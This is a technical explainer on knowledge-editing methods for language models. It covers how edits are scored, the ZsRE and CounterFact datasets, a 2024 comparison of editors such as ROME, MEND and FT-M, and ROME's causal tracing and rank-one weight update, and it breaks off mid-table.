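# Why some methods for editing knowledge in language models outperform others

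## What knowledge editing is and how it is scored

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's answer about one chosen fact while leaving its other answers unchanged. Language models learn facts from the text they train on, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining the whole model would correct them, but it would take a lot of time and computing. A knowledge editing method, or editor, aims to correct a single fact in seconds or minutes. Researchers have built dozens of editors, but they still only partly understand why some score far better than others on the standard tests.

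*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, includes one such edit. Given the prompt "The surface of the Queen Amina Statue is made of", the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 continued with "bronze, which is a durable and long-lasting material". The edit was meant to change bronze to limestone. Edited with ROME or MEND, the model wrote "limestone" and continued fluently about sedimentary rock. Edited with FT-L, a simple form of fine-tuning, it also wrote "limestone" but followed it with "The limestone used for the statue is limestone." With AdaLoRA, which trains small add-on matrices inside the model, it still answered "bronze".

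### The task

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Here the subject is the Queen Amina Statue, the relation is the material of its surface and the object is bronze. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, which the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) writes as (s, r, o → o\*). Many test edits deliberately insert false objects, because the test is too easy if the model already tends to give the new answer.

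Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state the goal as a condition on the whole model. Write $f_\theta$ for the original model, $f_{\theta_e}$ for the edited one, $x_e$ for the edit's prompt and $y_e$ for the new answer. Then for any prompt $x$:

$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

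An edit's scope includes the prompt itself and its rewordings but not unrelated prompts. Cases in between are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter condition, that all knowledge other than the edited piece stays the same. Taken literally, this means the model must not conclude that the statue now has a surface of sedimentary rock, yet they also score editors on whether the model draws such conclusions. Whoever designs the test therefore partly decides how far an edit should reach.

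### Where an edit acts in a transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the stream at token $i$ after layer $l$ is

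$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the position of the prompt's last word, "of", can draw on "Amina" and "Statue". The term $m$ comes from the MLP (feed-forward) layer, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Before the edit, "bronze" is the most probable.

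An MLP layer has two matrices:

$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a + h)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector. The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, widens it, typically to four times as many entries. Then $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and the second matrix, $W_{proj}$, returns the result to the width of the stream. Most editors that change weights change $W_{proj}$.

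The reason goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020), which proposed that MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, work as a memory. Each row of a layer's first matrix is a key that detects some pattern in the text so far. Each key is paired with a vector in the second matrix, called its value, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to how strongly their keys respond. To test this, Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys per layer from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. For example, one key in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

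The values gave weaker results. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next word matched the actual next word of the passage that most strongly activated its key in at most 3.5% of cases, which is low, though chance would give 0.0004%. In at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it, so we should not picture a single memory cell holding "bronze" for a particular statue.

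Meng and colleagues use a coarser version of the idea, which is the version relevant to editing. They treat the whole second matrix, $W_{proj}$, as the store. The key is the vector $k$ that enters the matrix, the value is the vector $v$ that comes out, and the matrix links many such pairs by satisfying $Wk \approx v$ for each. On this view, the statue's name produces a key, and $W_{proj}$ returns a value that carries properties of the statue. An edit changes $W_{proj}$ so that this key returns a value leading to "limestone", while other keys return almost the same values as before. From here on, "key" and "value" have this meaning and are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.

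### Five measures

Researchers judge an edit by testing the edited model with further prompts. The first prompt in the table comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the others imitate published tests.

| Measure | Test prompt | Answer wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The surface of the Queen Amina Statue is made of | limestone |
| Generalization | What material covers the outside of the Queen Amina Statue? | limestone |
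| Locality | The surface of Rodin's *The Thinker* is made of | bronze, as before |
| Portability | Which class of rock forms the surface of the Queen Amina Statue? | sedimentary |
| Capability | What is the SI unit of force? | newton, if the model could answer before |

Edit success is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it gives the new answer when that prompt is reworded. Locality is how often it gives the same answer as the original model to prompts outside the edit's scope, even if that answer was wrong. Capability is its score on a general benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects.

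Portability is the share of right answers to questions whose answers follow from the new fact. Yao and colleagues introduced it because rewordings often change only a few words. They replaced the subject with an alias, asked the question in reverse, or added a reasoning step. For example, if an edit changes the engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model's answer for the city where he studied should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. To keep the test fair, they dropped questions where the model lacked the linking fact, in this case the university's location. The fluent remarks about sedimentary rock in the statue example are not evidence of portability, because the word "limestone" was already in the text and the model needed only its old knowledge of limestone to continue.

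Some papers call edit success "reliability," "efficacy" or "rewrite score," and call locality "specificity." Zhang and colleagues include generalization in edit success, so their figures for it cover more than the term does here. Both they and Meng and colleagues also report fluency, which measures how varied the word sequences in a model's output are. Fluency drops when a model repeats itself, as the model edited with FT-L did about the statue.

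An editor can do well on one measure and fail another. One that changes nothing has perfect locality but no edit success. If an edit makes the model answer "limestone" to every question about a material, edit success and generalization are perfect, but locality fails because the model also says *The Thinker* is limestone. If the edit works only for the exact wording of the original prompt, edit success and locality are perfect, but generalization fails because the model still answers "bronze" when the question is reworded.

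Real editors come close to these caricatures. Yao and colleagues tested several on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, using the CounterFact dataset described below. FT-L had 99.90% edit success and 97.53% generalization, but only 1.02% locality. KnowledgeEditor, an early method, kept locality at 94.38% largely because it failed to make most edits, with an edit success of 13.40%. SERAC, which stores edits outside the model, scored above 98% on all three measures, but its portability was below 20% in every category and only 5.53% on questions that needed one extra step.

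An editing method can also score well on locality but damage the model's general capability. Yao and colleagues made 100 edits in a row to GPT-J, then tested the edited models on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, so guessing yields 50%. The model edited with ROME scored 52.12%, and the one edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, scored 74.62%. Yet ROME's locality on CounterFact was 93.61% when they scored each edit alone. Some of the difference between ROME's two results must come from the number of edits, since damage adds up, but a good locality score for single edits doesn't show that the model will still work well after a hundred.

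Zhang and colleagues made only five edits before testing and found little change, except that FT-L's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 45.39 to 34.60. Their MMLU scores are unlikely to show damage because the unedited model scored only 6.87, far below the 25 or so expected from guessing among four options.

### ZsRE and CounterFact

Two datasets supply most of the test prompts. One is ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to train systems that pull facts out of text by answering questions, and *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) adapted it for editing. A typical record has the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, and a clumsy rewording of the question produced by machine translation into another language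 and back. The edits insert true facts. To test locality, the record also includes a question on an unrelated subject, such as when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

That locality question is too far removed from the edited fact to reveal much damage. An edit could spoil a model's answers about every other tank without changing its answer about the strike. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answered 24.2% of these unrelated questions correctly before any edit, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven different editors. They concluded that the score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

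To address this problem, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that each replace a true object with a false one of the same kind. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. This record includes two rewordings to test generalization and ten neighbourhood prompts to test locality. Meng and colleagues wrote the neighbourhood prompts by searching the database Wikidata for other subjects that share both the relation and the true object. For Gazi University these are other organizations based in Ankara, so one prompt reads "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in", and the edited model should still give Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives Paris and Marseille as an example of neighbours, since both are in France. Similarly, *The Thinker* is a neighbour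 of the Queen Amina Statue because both are bronze.

CounterFact's locality test is hard because neighbours lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal representations, and their correct answer is the one the edit makes less likely. On GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning barely changed the locality score on ZsRE but cut it from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact.

Neighbourhood prompts miss some unwanted effects of an edit. They don't test the edited subject's other properties, and Yao and colleagues added prompts that do. For example, an edit that changes Grant Hill from a basketball player to a footballer should not change his nationality. They also tried putting the edited statement before a neighbourhood prompt, so that the model reads that Windows 98 was a product of IBM and then has to name the developer of Windows Media Center. ROME's locality on GPT-J was 50.35% on these prompts, compared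 with 93.61% on the ordinary ones.

The two datasets also came with different ways of counting a success. On ZsRE the new answer has to be the model's most probable one. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues required only that the new object be more probable than the old. By that rule an unedited GPT-2 XL already "succeeds" on 22.2% of records. Hase and colleagues use a graded score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest rise possible:

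$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose an edit raises the probability of "limestone" from 0.01 to 0.20, while "bronze" ends at 0.10 and "marble" at 0.40. The edit fails by the ZsRE rule, succeeds by the CounterFact rule, and has a rewrite score of 0.19. Researchers also disagree about teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model part of the correct answer during the test, and about whether scores of this kind carry over to ordinary use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) disputes that they do.

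### Families of editors

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact, often updating only one MLP layer. Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, identify the layers thought to hold a fact and then calculate a change to those layers. Hypernetwork methods train a second network to produce the weight changes. Examples are MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), and KnowledgeEditor, by De Cao and colleagues.

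A fourth family leaves the original weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, in an outside memory or in extra parameters attached to the model. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classifies editors mainly by whether they modify the model's parameters or preserve them. The following sections cover editors that change weights, because the question of which weights to change and how applies only to them. SERAC and related methods are included for comparison.

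## The 2024 comparison that posed the question

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper includes the Queen Amina Statue edit, ran eight editors on the same model and asked why the best ones did better than the rest. They wrote that "the reasons behind their superior performance compared to other approaches remain elusive." In their corrected results, ROME, which locates a fact before editing it, changes more unrelated answers than a well-designed form of fine-tuning does. MEND, which does not locate facts, has better locality than either. These results don't support reading the quoted sentence as a claim that methods that locate facts beat fine-tuning for unknown reasons.

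### Datasets and editors

Zhang and colleagues tested the editors on KnowEdit, a benchmark they put together from six existing datasets. Three of them consist of single facts:

- WikiData-recent has 1,266 test edits, built from facts that entered the Wikidata database after July 2022.
- ZsRE supplies 1,230 edits, with new locality questions in place of the original ones.
- WikiData-counterfact has 885 false facts about popular subjects, and is a different dataset from CounterFact.

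The other three are further from the usual task. In WikiBio, the edits take biographies written by GPT-3 and replace the invented sentences with sentences from Wikipedia. In ConvSent, the edits change the sentiment the model expresses about a topic such as bananas. In Sanitation, they remove private information such as a home address, so that the model replies "I don't know."

The model was the same version of Llama 2 as in the statue example. Besides MEND, ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, the editing methods included AdaLoRA, SERAC and ICE, which puts "Imagine that" and the new fact in front of the question. The team ran everything with its own software, EasyEdit, which it documents in *EasyEdit: An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*.

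On the fact datasets, an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's most probable output. The locality questions include some about the edited subject's other properties, whereas those in CounterFact are about neighbouring subjects, a difference that matters for ROME.

### Results

The table shows the results, as percentages, for five editing methods that change a model's weights. These figures include the corrections that Zhang and colleagues released in November 2024. Edit success includes success on reworded versions of the prompt.

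| Editor | Family | WikiData-recent: edit success | WikiData-recent: locality | ZsRE: edit success | ZsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | Hypernetwork | 95.75 | 94.76 | 96.74 | 92.79 |
| ROME | Locate-then-edit | 97.18 | 54.77 | 96.77 | 53.67 |
| MEMIT | Locate-then-edit | 97.05 | 52.15 | 95.37 | 48.32 |
| FT-L | Fine-tuning | 55.75 | 43.70 | 53.93 | 73.42 |
| FT-M | Fine-tuning | 100.00 | 64.33 | 99.98 | 89.78 |

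MEND had the best locality of the five on both datasets. It is a hypernetwork method, so its lead is not evidence that locating a fact helps. The two locate-then-edit methods succeeded at nearly all their edits but changed about half of the answers they should have left alone. ROME's locality was 54.77% and 53.67%, below FT-M's 64.33% and 89.78%.

FT-M was the best editor overall. It made nearly every edit, and of the other four only MEND had better locality. But on WikiData-recent, MEND led in locality by 30 points, so a user who cares most about avoiding side effects would choose MEND there.

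The table shows one clear win for locate-then-edit methods over fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT had edit success above 95%, while FT-L's was little more than 50%. FT-L was for some time the usual fine-tuning baseline, and a comparison that included only FT-L would suggest that fine-tuning is a poor way to edit facts.

MEND's advantage in locality does not hold everywhere either. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues measured a locality of 37.9% for MEND and 75.4% for ROME, both on GPT-2 XL. The choice of locality questions is a more likely explanation for this reversal than a lack of suitable training data for MEND, whose locality fell to 5.5% after training on CounterFact itself. ROME changes what the model retrieves when it reads the subject's name, so it is especially likely to disturb the subject's other properties, which KnowEdit tests and CounterFact does not. The models also differ, so the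 two sets of results cannot settle the matter.

The editors' ranking also depends on the kind of edit. In the first version of the results, ROME succeeded on 85.00% of the Sanitation edits and MEND on none. On ConvSent, no editor scored above 63%.

### The corrections of November 2024

Zhang and colleagues first released the paper in January 2024. In November they replaced the main results after tuning AdaLoRA and fixing bugs that affected ROME and MEMIT. Some of the changes were as large as the differences between editors that they had set out to explain. ROME's locality on ZsRE rose from 27.14% to 53.67%, and its edit success on WikiData-recent rose from 85.08% to 97.18%. Its locality on WikiData-recent fell from 66.2% to 54.77%, although the team described the new results as better.

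Some of the accompanying text still describes the old results, so the updated table is the better guide where the two disagree. For example, Zhang and colleagues took FT-L's many irrelevant answers as a sign that fine-tuning may have the wrong objective for changing single facts, but FT-M, which is also fine-tuning, had the highest edit success in the table. AdaLoRA's reported failure on the Queen Amina Statue also predates the tuning.

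### FT-L and FT-M

Both baselines train a single MLP layer on the new fact, but they use different objectives. *KLOD* (2026), which compares a newer editor with both, describes FT-L as training the model's prediction at the last token of the prompt, and FT-M as training it on the full answer. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the new answer. FT-L minimizes

$$L_{\text{FT-L}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x)$$

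and FT-M minimizes

$$L_{\text{FT-M}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The second is the ordinary objective for training a language model to give an answer. It trains the model to make each answer token probable given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The "M" refers to masking, which excludes the prompt's tokens from the loss.

Suppose the model splits "limestone" into the tokens "lim" and "estone". FT-M trains it to produce "lim" after "is made of" and "estone" after "lim". Both probabilities can approach 1. FT-L trains it to produce both tokens at the same position, immediately after "of". Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the loss is lowest when each is one half. Even a perfectly trained model would be as likely to start with "estone" as with "lim", and the objective doesn't train it to put "estone" second.

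The two objectives are the same when the answer is a single token, but in *KLOD*'s experiments, 77.1% of ZsRE answers had more than one token. FT-L's flaw therefore affects most ZsRE edits and probably accounts for much of its low edit success.

FT-L also limits how far each weight can move. It descends from a baseline of Meng and colleagues, who trained one layer with the optimizer Adam and added the constraint

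$$\max_{i,j} |\Delta W_{ij}| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change to the weight matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The aim was to protect other knowledge, and on GPT-2 XL it worked to some extent. Compared with unconstrained fine-tuning of one layer, the constraint raised locality on CounterFact from 40.4% to 70.3%. But generalization fell from 87.9% to 48.7%.

The EasyEdit team added FT-M on 1 March 2024 in response to a user's issue report, and says it performs better than ROME's implementation of FT-L. The paper had first appeared two months earlier, so the first version of its comparison did not include FT-M. Besides FT-L, that version had a fine-tuning baseline that trained the whole model on the edit. Its locality was only 3.65% on WikiData-recent and 0.31% on ZsRE, and after five edits the model scored zero on TriviaQA.

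Later work also found that training on a single position works poorly. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) tested edits that consist of free text instead of a subject, relation and object. Settings that computed the loss only on the final prediction token were over 50% behind settings that used all the answer's tokens. The gap would probably be smaller for single facts, because their answers are shorter. Other researchers have since fixed more of fine-tuning's problems and found it unexpectedly strong on editing tasks.

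### Are the best edits concentrated in a few weights?

Zhang and colleagues made two attempts to explain the ranking. Both examine the weight change itself. An editor replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \Delta W_{\text{edit}}$$

and they compared $\Delta W_{\text{edit}}$ for MEND, ROME, MEMIT and FT-L. Their hypothesis was that changing one fact should require changes to only a small part of the matrix.

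Zhang and colleagues drew heatmaps of the weight changes, with darker cells marking larger changes. The changes were concentrated for MEND, ROME and MEMIT. With ROME and MEMIT, they fell mainly in one or several columns of the second MLP matrix, $W_{proj}$. Fine-tuning spread its changes much more evenly. Zhang and colleagues argued that FT-L disturbs more of what the model knows because it alters more of the matrix. They connected this with its most common error on ZsRE, producing text unrelated to the fact, which made up 47.3% of its failures.

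This is plausible, and an earlier experiment gives it some support. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of BART, a small language model, on a new answer, the model kept 67.55% of its other answers. When they trained only the first layer, it kept 91.43%, though generalization fell from 97.77% to 89.86%. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because they varied how much of the model they trained. But FT-L already trains just one layer, so the number of layers trained cannot explain why ROME does better than FT-L.

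The locality scores are a more serious problem for the idea that concentrated changes protect other knowledge. If they did, ROME and MEMIT should have better locality than FT-L. On WikiData-recent they do, by about 10 points, but on ZsRE, FT-L's locality is 73.42%, about 20 points above ROME's and 25 above MEMIT's. MEND and ROME both make concentrated changes, yet their locality differs by about 40 points on each dataset.

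The way the editors work also explains part of the pattern in the heatmaps. ROME's change is a rank-one update, a column vector $u$ times a row vector $v^\top$, so column $j$ of the change is $u$ multiplied by the single number $v_j$. If a few entries of $v$ are much larger than the rest, the heatmap will have a few dark columns. Zhang and colleagues took the concentration of changes in $W_{proj}$ to be consistent with earlier research that placed factual knowledge there. But the designers of ROME and MEMIT chose to edit that matrix because of such research, so finding their changes in it does not independently confirm the research.

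Fine-tuning's even spread has a mundane cause as well. De Cao and colleagues, whose heatmaps were the model for these, saw the same pattern and attributed it to the optimizer. Optimizers with adaptive learning rates divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. For Adam, the first step is approximately

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|}$$

where $g$ is the gradient for one weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as a weight with a gradient of 1. De Cao and colleagues noted that the size of the gradient begins to matter only after a couple of steps, while one step is usually enough to change an answer. The cap on each weight in FT-L would flatten the pattern further, since it limits the largest changes first. So the even spread may reveal more about Adam than about how fine-tuning stores a fact.

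Finally, the heatmaps include FT-L but not FT-M. FT-M also trains a whole matrix by gradient descent, so its changes are probably spread out too. FT-M had higher edit success and better locality than ROME on both datasets, so if its changes are spread out, concentration cannot be what makes an edit good. A heatmap of FT-M would be an easy way to check.

### Does the new answer appear in the changed weights?

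The second analysis tested whether the changed weights contain the new answer in readable form. Each column of $W_{proj}$ is a vector with the same width as the residual stream. Multiplying it by the model's embedding matrix, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary, gives each token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are roughly the ones the column makes the model more likely to write.

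Zhang and colleagues used only ZsRE edits on which all four editors had succeeded. For each edit, they picked the five columns that had changed most and converted them into token scores, once with the weights from before the edit and once with the weights from after it. Hit@50 is the share of cases in which the new answer is among the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and Hit@10 is the same for the top ten.

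MEND's Hit@50 was already above 90% before the edit, and afterward the new answer was the highest-scoring token in more than 90% of cases. MEMIT's Hit@50 rose from 59.7% to 70.2%, while ROME's and FT-L's scores did not rise. Zhang and colleagues suggested that MEND might find the neurons that hold the target knowledge without a separate step to locate them.

The high score before the edit may have a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues note that MEND changes the last three layers and ROME the fifth. This version of Llama 2 has 32 layers. A column in one of the last layers feeds almost directly into the model's choice of next token, so it can naturally be read as a list of words. A column in the fifth layer affects the answer only after many more layers have processed it. The method therefore suits MEND's edits better than ROME's. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT also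 changes fairly early layers and its score did rise.

The ROME result is the clearest sign that this test doesn't measure the quality of an edit. ROME successfully edited the model's answer in every case in the sample, but the new answer became no easier to find in the changed columns. ROME and MEMIT also have nearly the same edit success and locality, but only MEMIT's Hit@50 rose.

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) offers a likely reason. It traces an edit that makes "Intel" the answer to a question about a controller. After ROME's edit, the new information sits at the position of the subject's name. An attention head in a later layer, which previously copied the word "controller" from that position, now extracts "Intel". The answer therefore depends on both the changed MLP layer and the attention head, and the layer's columns need not resemble the word "Intel" on their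 own. FT-M wrote the answer directly into the layer it trained, and "Intel" immediately became the top-ranked token. FT-M might well have scored highly on Zhang and colleagues' vocabulary test, which did not include it. But the test still would not have distinguished good edits from bad ones, because the models edited with ROME and FT-M both also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server.

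### The three open questions

Zhang and colleagues called for more work on three questions, including why editors that change weights differ so much from each other. Their two analyses compare finished edits, but the editors differ at once in which layers they change, how they calculate the change, and whether they learn from example edits beforehand. To isolate a cause, an experiment would have to vary one of these while holding the others fixed. For MEND, training data is an obvious candidate, because MEND's locality on WikiData-recent fell from 94.76% to 66.57% when Zhang's team trained its hypernetwork on ZsRE instead.

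Another question is how editing compares with fine-tuning. When FT-L is the baseline, this means explaining why fine-tuning fails. FT-M's results shift the question to what specialized editors add, and for ROME and MEMIT the answer is not obvious from the KnowEdit scores.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether methods for locating knowledge work well enough to guide an edit. Hase and colleagues had already found that the place causal tracing identifies does not predict where an edit will succeed. Zhang and colleagues added a small test, in which causal tracing pointed to roughly the same layers for different facts about the Japanese band SMAP, and concluded that the method seems to locate the subject, not the whole fact.

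## ROME: locating a fact and changing one weight matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a fact by altering one matrix in one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues designed it in 2022 to test a theory about where GPT models store facts. They did not present it as a practical way to update large models, but many later comparisons of editors include it. Meng's team used a technique called causal tracing to choose where to edit, then calculated the edit by solving a least-squares problem.

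### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much each internal state of a model contributes to a correct answer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researchers save every hidden state, meaning the residual stream at each token after each layer.
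2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's ordinary token vectors. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they add noise to the subject again but put back one hidden state from the clean run. Everything after that state is computed as usual.

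If putting back one state makes "Seattle" probable again, that state carries information the model needs. The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

where $o$ is the correct object.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

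States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected because the model computes its answer from them. The effect at the end of the subject's name was new. At that token, restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. The researchers then restored a hidden state but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that the effect of those layers passes through the MLP layers above them. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not have a similar effect.

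From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. If this is right, changing what a middle MLP layer returns for the statue's name should change the model's answers about the statue. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues chose to edit layer 18, near the center of the MLP effect. The default for GPT-J is layer 6, which Hase and colleagues note also comes from averaged tracing results.

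The last token of the name matters because GPT models process text from left to right, so at "Space" the model has no information about "Needle" yet. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that this reason does not apply to diffusion language models, where each token can draw on the words on both sides of it. In those models, the best position for an edit has to be found by experiment.

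Some facts don't fit the average pattern. The decisive token is "Windows" when GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" when it names the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters. ROME would still edit at the last token of each subject, "Player" and "Electric".

Tracing also doesn't single out one layer. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored about ten neighboring layers at a time. They conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, and relied on the success of their edits to justify choosing just one. Hase and colleagues later found that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

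Two later papers tested how far the tracing results carry over to other models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) swapped the subject for another one, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé, instead of adding noise, because noise can put a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Their model, Mamba, has neither attention nor MLP layers, but states at the last subject token in early to middle layers again had strong effects. Unlike MLP layers in transformers, no component of Mamba had a strong effect only at that site. ROME still worked on each of three matrices over a range of early to middle layers, so it can work even when tracing doesn't pick out a single component.

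*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the early MLP effect in GPT and LLaMA models, but found a larger effect from early attention layers in Qwen models. The evidence for Qwen is mixed because holding those attention layers at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect, and Choe and colleagues confirmed their finding only with a harsher test that set the layers' outputs to zero. If they are right, the original argument for editing MLP layers is weaker for Qwen.

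### Choosing the key and the value

For the Queen Amina Statue edit, ROME takes as its key the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at the last token of the statue's name. It varies with the words before the name, so ROME puts several short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$ and averages the results:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Without these texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. That score is the harmonic mean of edit success, generalization and locality.

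ROME finds the value by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP layer's output at the same token with a vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $p$ is the edit's prompt, $o_*$ is the new object, and $P_z$ is the model's output with $z$ in place. The first term makes "limestone" probable after the prompt, whichever random text comes before it. In the second term, $p'$ is "Queen Amina Statue is a", and the KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions after those words have moved from the original ones. This term penalizes values of $z$ that make the model less likely to identify the subject as a statue. The optimized $z$ is $v_*$.

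Before ROME changes any weights, it does something close to fine-tuning. It uses gradient descent to make the new answer probable, but it trains one vector instead of a whole matrix.

### Solving for the weight change

The edited matrix $W'$ must return $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. Many matrices do, and ROME chooses the one that best preserves the values of other keys. Let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text, and the columns of $V$ their values. The problem is

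$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all entries.

Meng and colleagues assume that the original matrix $W$ is already the best least-squares fit to these pairs, so that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Write $\Delta = W' - W$ for the change to the matrix. The error then splits into two parts:

$$\|W'K - V\|^2 = \|WK - V\|^2 + \|\Delta K\|^2$$

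The edit can't affect the first part, so ROME minimizes the second, the total disturbance to the values of existing keys. The edit must also satisfy $\Delta k_* = r$, where $r = v_* - Wk_*$ is the new value minus the old one.

Let $C = KK^\top$. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

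Putting this into $\Delta k_* = r$ gives $\Lambda = r / (k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*)$, and the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the uncentered covariance of the keys, meaning that the average key is not subtracted first. It records how large each entry of a key tends to be and which entries tend to be large together. Multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the edit, because the constant cancels. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text and could reuse it for every edit to the same layer.

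A simpler rank-one change would also return $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top k_*}$$

ROME's version minimizes the change to the layer's outputs on ordinary text, rather than the change to the weights, as this plain version does.

To see the difference, take some other key $k$. The plain edit changes its value by $r$ times $k^\top k_* / k_*^\top k_*$. ROME changes it by $r$ times

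$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Suppose that keys have only two entries, with

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In ordinary text, then, the square of the first entry is on average nine times the square of the second. The first direction is common and the second is rare. Here $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9,\ 1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 10/9$, which gives these changes:

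| Key | Plain rank-one change | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | $r$ | $r$ |
| (1, 0), the common direction | $0.5r$ | $0.1r$ |
| (0, 1), the rare direction | $0.5r$ | $0.9r$ |

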